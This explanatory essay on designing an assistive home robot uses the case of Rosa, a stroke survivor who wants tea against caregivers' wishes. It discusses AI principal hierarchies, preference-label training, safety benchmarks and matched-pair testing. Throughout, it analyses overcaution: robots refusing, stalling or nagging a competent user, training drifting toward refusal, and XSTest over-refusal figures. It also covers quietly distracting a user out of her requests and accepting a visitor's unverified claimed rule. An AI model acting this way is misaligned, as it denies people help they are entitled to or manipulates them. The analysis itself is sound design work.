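OpenAI introduced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (customers who build products on its models) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits that remain.

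The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that this ranking is fundamentally unchanged, so the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), still shows how it works. When a developer's instruction conflicts with a user's, the model follows the developer's. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out in an open market.

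When a request seems to go against the user's interests, the 2025 version lets the model push back politely, provided it respects the user's final decision. According to the new version, which Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, such as the chance of regretting an angry email, but it may not treat a decision it predicts the user will eventually make as one they have already made. This guidance supports bringing Rosa the tea, but only if nobody with a higher rank has told the model otherwise.

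Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the company's Claude models, calls the businesses *operators*. Under it, Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a manager, and follow an odd restriction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather.

Operators may limit what Claude does for users, but they may not use Claude against users. If an operator and a user want conflicting things, Claude should side with the operator unless that would mean actively harming users, deceiving them in ways that damage their interests, or keeping them from help they urgently need, among other exceptions. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should never manipulate them with threats or false urgency.

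*Claude's Constitution*, written largely by Askell and Carlsmith, also asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". It counts condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions as a fault, and says that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. By contrast, the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has the model default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. Inaction by a chatbot often has mild consequences, but if Rosa's robot does nothing, she doesn't get her drink.

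### Where the roles fail to fit a home

Rosa is clearly the user, and the robot company is the developer or operator. The daughter is harder to place. She configured the robot, as an operator would, but she isn't running a business, and her mother lives with the result. Her authority over the model may depend on where a programmer decided to put the text she typed:

| Where the company puts "no thin drinks" | What happens when Rosa asks for tea |
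|---|---|
| Among the company's own instructions | The daughter's rule outranks the request |
| In a message from a second user | Under OpenAI's ranking, Rosa's later request replaces the rule, until the daughter forbids tea again |
| In a document for the model to consult | The rule is information, so the robot can tell Rosa about it and then do as she asks |

The last arrangement fits Rosa's case best. Both companies already have their models treat instructions inside a document as information by default. The robot company could add its own instruction that Rosa's informed decisions about risks to herself take priority over caregivers' settings. Anthropic's ranking allows this, because Anthropic lets operators give users extra permissions.

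If the company does nothing, some of the reasoning behind the ranking no longer holds. OpenAI's market argument depends on dissatisfied users being able to switch to a competitor, but Rosa's daughter may have chosen the robot, and Rosa can't easily replace it. Anthropic's requirement that Claude admit what it can't help with is useful to someone who has another source of help, which Rosa may not have. It is also harder to distinguish limiting help from working against the user when the robot does what the user's own arms and legs can't.

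Anthropic has Claude be less wary of unverified instructions that ask for more caution. If text in a user's message claims to come from the operator and forbids swearing, Claude can comply, because it would stop swearing if the user asked. This reasoning works only when the person asking for the restriction is also the person it affects. In Rosa's home, a robot with the same habit could accept a visitor's claim that "the company doesn't allow thin drinks."

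Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so a robot maker can't assume that Rosa will get her tea just because a document says she should.

### A training recipe

The company would first write down its policy and the reasons for it. Askell and Carlsmith note that clear rules are predictable and make violations easier to spot, but can go wrong in situations nobody foresaw. They generally prefer to cultivate judgement, and think firm rules make most sense when, for example, mistakes would be severe. For Rosa's robot, this suggests a fixed rule about hot drinks near children, and principles with explanations for most other things.

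They also warn that training a model on a narrow behavior can change how it behaves more broadly. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, the model might learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting people's needs. Similarly, a robot trained only to refuse whatever a clinician has advised against might start refusing requests that involve salt, stairs or late nights.

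Next, the company needs example cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. A story in which a confused Rosa asks for boiling tea while a child plays at her feet would have this fault. The robot should hold back, but the story doesn't show whether the confusion or the child is the reason. The model would learn more from a pair of stories that are identical except for the child.

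Details that shouldn't matter have to vary across the examples too. If every competent user in them speaks in full sentences, the model may learn to treat fluent speech as a sign of competence. The robot could then refuse to make tea for a competent stroke survivor who often picks the wrong word.

The company can then collect *preference labels*. People read a case and two possible responses, and mark the one they prefer. A common method uses these labels to train a second model, which gives each response a score. The scores are meant to satisfy this formula, where *s* stands for a response's score and *e* is about 2.718:

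Probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*A − *s*B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If people prefer A four times out of five, A's score has to be about 1.39 higher.

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train an existing model on new material. The robot's model first learns to imitate the good responses in the example cases. It then produces its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The company should set some cases aside for testing before training begins, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen without having learned the policy.

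After delivering the robot, the company can use feedback from homes to correct mistakes nobody anticipated, but it has to choose carefully what counts as success. Suppose the robot refuses Rosa's requests for tea for a month and she stops asking. If the company measured success by how rarely users argue with the robot, it would record an improvement, and the next round of training would make its robots refuse more.

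### Whose labels count

Suppose the company shows labellers Rosa's case and asks whether the robot should bring the tea or withhold it until a caregiver agrees. Imagine that 80% of caregivers prefer withholding it and 30% of users do. With 400 labels, the result depends on who gave them:

| Labels collected | Share that prefer withholding | Score advantage for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 400 from caregivers | 80% | 1.39 |
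| 300 from caregivers, 100 from users | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| 200 from each | 55% | 0.20 |
| 400 from users | 30% | −0.85 |

In the first three rows, training would push the robot towards withholding the tea. Training favours whichever response scores higher, so strong enough training can turn a 55% majority preference for withholding it into a robot that nearly always refuses.

The percentages are invented, but caregivers do have reasons to lean this way. If Rosa gets pneumonia, they may have to nurse her or answer for what happened, while a refusal mostly harms Rosa.

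Recruiting equal numbers from each group doesn't solve the problem, as the third row shows, and using only users' labels would let a different majority decide for her. The company should instead set a policy that a competent, informed user may have the tea, and ask each group to label what it knows about. Care workers and swallowing therapists can judge whether the robot noticed that someone was choking or slumping. Users can judge whether a warning was patronising, or whether the robot should have asked one question before a drink instead of three.

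Labellers also need the relevant facts. Someone who sees only a video of a robot handing tea to a woman with a swallowing problem might reasonably mark it as dangerous. The label would be of little use unless the labeller knew that she had been told about the risk and accepted it.

### When the robot learns from one person

A robot can also learn about Rosa herself, such as how much milk she takes or which chair she prefers. Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, examine this kind of personalisation for people with dementia. They identify four risks:

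- The robot learns something wrong and endangers the person.
- It infringes on the person's autonomy.
- The person becomes isolated, for example by coming to prefer the robot to other people.
- The robot's design exploits what it knows, for example by getting the person to buy things.

Most methods for learning preferences assume that preferences and abilities stay the same. Dementia changes both, sometimes within a day, because many people with dementia become more confused and agitated towards evening. A new robot also has no data about the person, and many methods learn by trying different actions, which could distress someone who is easily overstimulated. Software developed with people without dementia may also work badly for people who have it. One facial analysis system was fairly accurate for older adults without dementia but much less accurate for those with it.

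Another method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, has a robot watch an expert and infer what the expert is trying to achieve. Kubota and colleagues worry mainly that this demands time from caregivers and clinicians who are already overburdened. In Rosa's home, the robot would also learn to say no if it learned by watching her daughter, who says no every time Rosa asks for tea. Since nobody would have entered this as a rule, Rosa would have no setting to object to.

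Kubota and colleagues devote the most discussion to a case from a caregiver. A woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer felt ill and wanted to eat only popsicles, more than ten a day. She enjoyed them, but eating so many upset her stomach and affected her blood sugar. Caregivers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" by refusing her, so that they wouldn't have to.

Kubota and colleagues consider whether the robot should let the woman have the final say, restrict her, explain the problem to her, or distract her. They think people will probably expect the robot to put her health first, but they call the right behaviour an open question. A robot that knows her well might be especially good at distracting her, which could protect her health but would still restrict her autonomy.

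If dementia has left the woman unable to weigh the risk, distracting her may be kinder than a flat refusal. Using the same tactic on Rosa would be objectionable. A robot that had learned to mention her grandchildren whenever she asked for tea could keep her from drinking it without refusing, and she might never notice. The company should let the robot learn how Rosa likes things done, but not how to talk her out of what she asks for.

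### Robot constitutions and safety benchmarks

Google DeepMind's AutoRT system (2024) used language models to propose tasks for a fleet of robots and gave the robots a "robot constitution", a set of written principles partly inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. One rule barred the robots from attempting tasks involving people or animals. The rule made sense for robots collecting training data in office buildings, but an assistive robot that followed it couldn't hand Rosa a drink.

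In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated dangerous situations from photographs of real places and hospital injury reports, and released them as the ASIMOV benchmark. *Semantic safety* means avoiding actions that are dangerous because of what they involve, such as putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove, as well as avoiding collisions. The researchers also used software to write constitutions, or sets of rules, from such material and then amend the rules to make them more nuanced. With the best of these constitutions, a model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or one written by people.

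The amending process could be useful for Rosa. A rule such as "do not serve drinks that a clinician has advised against" would improve if somebody tested it against the case of a competent user who knows the risk. But injury reports are unlikely to provide such cases. They describe how people got hurt, but usually not whether they understood and accepted the danger, and they leave out everyone who took the same risk and was fine.

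Other tests measure unsafe compliance and needless refusal separately. SafeAgentBench (2024) gave language-model agents 750 household tasks in a simulator, some of them hazardous. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that the researchers described in detail. XSTest (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, measures needless refusals by chatbots. It contains 250 safe requests and, for contrast, 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe requests merely sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2, in its standard setup, refused 38% of the safe requests outright.

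Newer models would score differently, but the results show why a company needs to measure both mistakes. Neither test focuses on a competent person who accepts a risk to herself, so a robot could do well on both tests and still refuse Rosa every afternoon.

### A test with matched pairs

The company can fill this gap with a test of its own. Each item would be a pair of cases that differ in one fact:

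| Fact that changes | First case | Second case | How the robot's response should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Rosa explains the risk correctly | Rosa denies that she had a stroke | It brings the tea in the first case and phones the person she has named in the second |
| Third-party risk | The grandchild is at school | The grandchild is playing in the robot's path | It brings the tea in the first case and waits in the second |
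| Severity | Her doctor expects another chest infection to be mild | Her doctor has just warned that another could easily kill her | In the second case, it makes sure she has heard the warning, then brings the tea if she still wants it |
| Ownership | Rosa bought the robot | Her daughter bought it | It shouldn't change |
| Disability | Rosa can't walk | Rosa can walk but has asked the robot to make the tea | It shouldn't change |

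Everything else should stay the same, including Rosa's words, her voice and the time of day. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a way to produce such material. The company used models to generate test prompts for each principle and had human experts review them. For Rosa's robot, the experts should include people who depend on assistive robots.

The testers would count two kinds of mistake separately. *Wrongful refusal* means the robot withholds the tea when the policy requires bringing it, which includes stalling for forty minutes or nagging her until she gives up. *Wrongful compliance* means the robot brings the tea when it should have waited or called someone.

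Suppose two robots each face 300 pairs in which one case calls for bringing the tea and the other for holding it back:

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful compliance | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 90 of 300 (30%) | 3 of 300 (1%) | 507 of 600 (84.5%) |
| Robot B | 15 of 300 (5%) | 78 of 300 (26%) | 507 of 600 (84.5%) |

The two robots have the same overall score, but they make different mistakes. If Rosa asked once a day, Robot A would refuse her about twice a week. Robot B would often carry hot tea past a child or miss a sign that its user was confused. The company should also report results for each changed fact, since a mistake about a child's safety is worse than an extra phone call.

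Testers should also count how often the robot gets both cases in a pair right. A robot that always refused would get half of the 600 cases right but no complete pairs.

For ownership and disability, they would look for pairs in which the response changes although it shouldn't. Suppose Rosa is competent and informed in 200 ownership pairs, with these results:

| | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| The robot brings the tea in both cases | 150 |
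| It refuses in both | 20 |
| It refuses only when the daughter owns it | 27 |
| It refuses only when Rosa owns it | 3 |

The robot refuses in 23.5% of cases when the daughter owns it and 11.5% when Rosa does. Its responses differ in 30 pairs, which split 27 to 3. If ownership made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would happen less than once in 100,000 tries. The robot has almost certainly learned to favour the owner, perhaps because its labellers did.

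### What zero failures in 300 trials means

Suppose the company then fixes the worst problems and runs 300 new trials with a child in the robot's path, and the robot waits every time. It could still sometimes fail to wait. A robot that failed once in every 1,000 trials would have about a 74% chance of waiting in all 300 (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

If testers see no failures in 300 trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below roughly 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit when there are no failures. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for one in 10,000, about 30,000.

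A failure rate just under 1% may not be good enough. If 10,000 households each had one such moment a day, there would be nearly 100 failures a day. So the company shouldn't rely on the model alone to keep hot drinks away from children. A runtime enforcer and a cup with a tight lid would protect them even when the model made a mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real homes. Suppose the testers wrote ten situations and reworded each 30 times. If the robot's mistakes depend on the situation and not the wording, the testers have effectively run about ten trials. Zero failures in ten trials would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

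Finally, the 300 trials cover only wrongful compliance, so the company also needs new trials that count wrongful refusals.

### From simulation to Rosa's kitchen

Simulation is the cheapest way to run thousands of trials, and it can't scald a real child. Another language model can play Rosa and ask for tea in hundreds of ways. But a simulated Rosa may be more articulate and patient than a real person, and the simulator may give the robot the child's exact position, which a camera can't always provide. The next trials should therefore use the physical robot, with a mannequin for the child and cool water in the cup.

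Before the robot acts by itself in anyone's home, the company could run it in *shadow mode*. A person handles Rosa's requests as usual while the robot records what it would have done. Rosa can then say which of its choices she would have objected to. This reveals many mistakes before they affect her, although it can't show how she would react if the robot actually refused a request.

In supervised trials, the robot acts while a trained person is present and can step in. Twenty households with one relevant request each per day would produce 300 trials in 15 days. These would provide less evidence than 300 independent trials, because the same people repeat their habits. People may also behave differently in front of a supervisor. Rosa, for example, might not mention that she hates the reminders if the person who wrote them is in the room.

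The company should repeat the matched-pair test whenever it updates the model. An update meant to improve the robot's grip might also change how it responds to a request for tea.

### Logs and appeals

When something goes wrong at home, somebody needs to find out why. A useful log entry would record what Rosa asked for, what the robot believed about her and the room, which rule the robot applied and who wrote that rule, what the robot did, how long it took, and which version of the model it was running. The robot's own explanation isn't enough, because a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

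Detailed logs are also a risk. Kubota and colleagues warn that personal data collected over a long time can let software predict people's behaviour and put them at risk of manipulation. Rosa should be able to read her log, and the robot should delete entries after a set period unless she is disputing one. The company could ask to keep counts, such as how often its robots refuse drinks, without keeping a record of what Rosa drank.

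Rosa also needs a way to appeal. If the robot holds back her tea, she should be able to say "get me someone" and have it phone the person she has named. That person should be able to tell the robot to bring the tea, unless someone else is in danger. For complaints that can wait, she needs someone at the company who will look at the log, answer within a few days and correct any mistake. It's also worth giving her a phone number on paper, so she can complain without going through the robot that refused her.

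If the company agrees that a refusal was wrong, it should add the case to its training examples and write a new matched pair for the test. Correcting only Rosa's robot would leave the same fault in everyone else's.

People appeal when a robot refuses them but rarely when it does what they asked, so a company that learned only from appeals would gradually make its robots too compliant. It should also check a random sample of the requests its robots granted, with users' permission. Users who have given up asking for tea won't appeal at all, so somebody should visit them occasionally and ask what they have stopped asking for.
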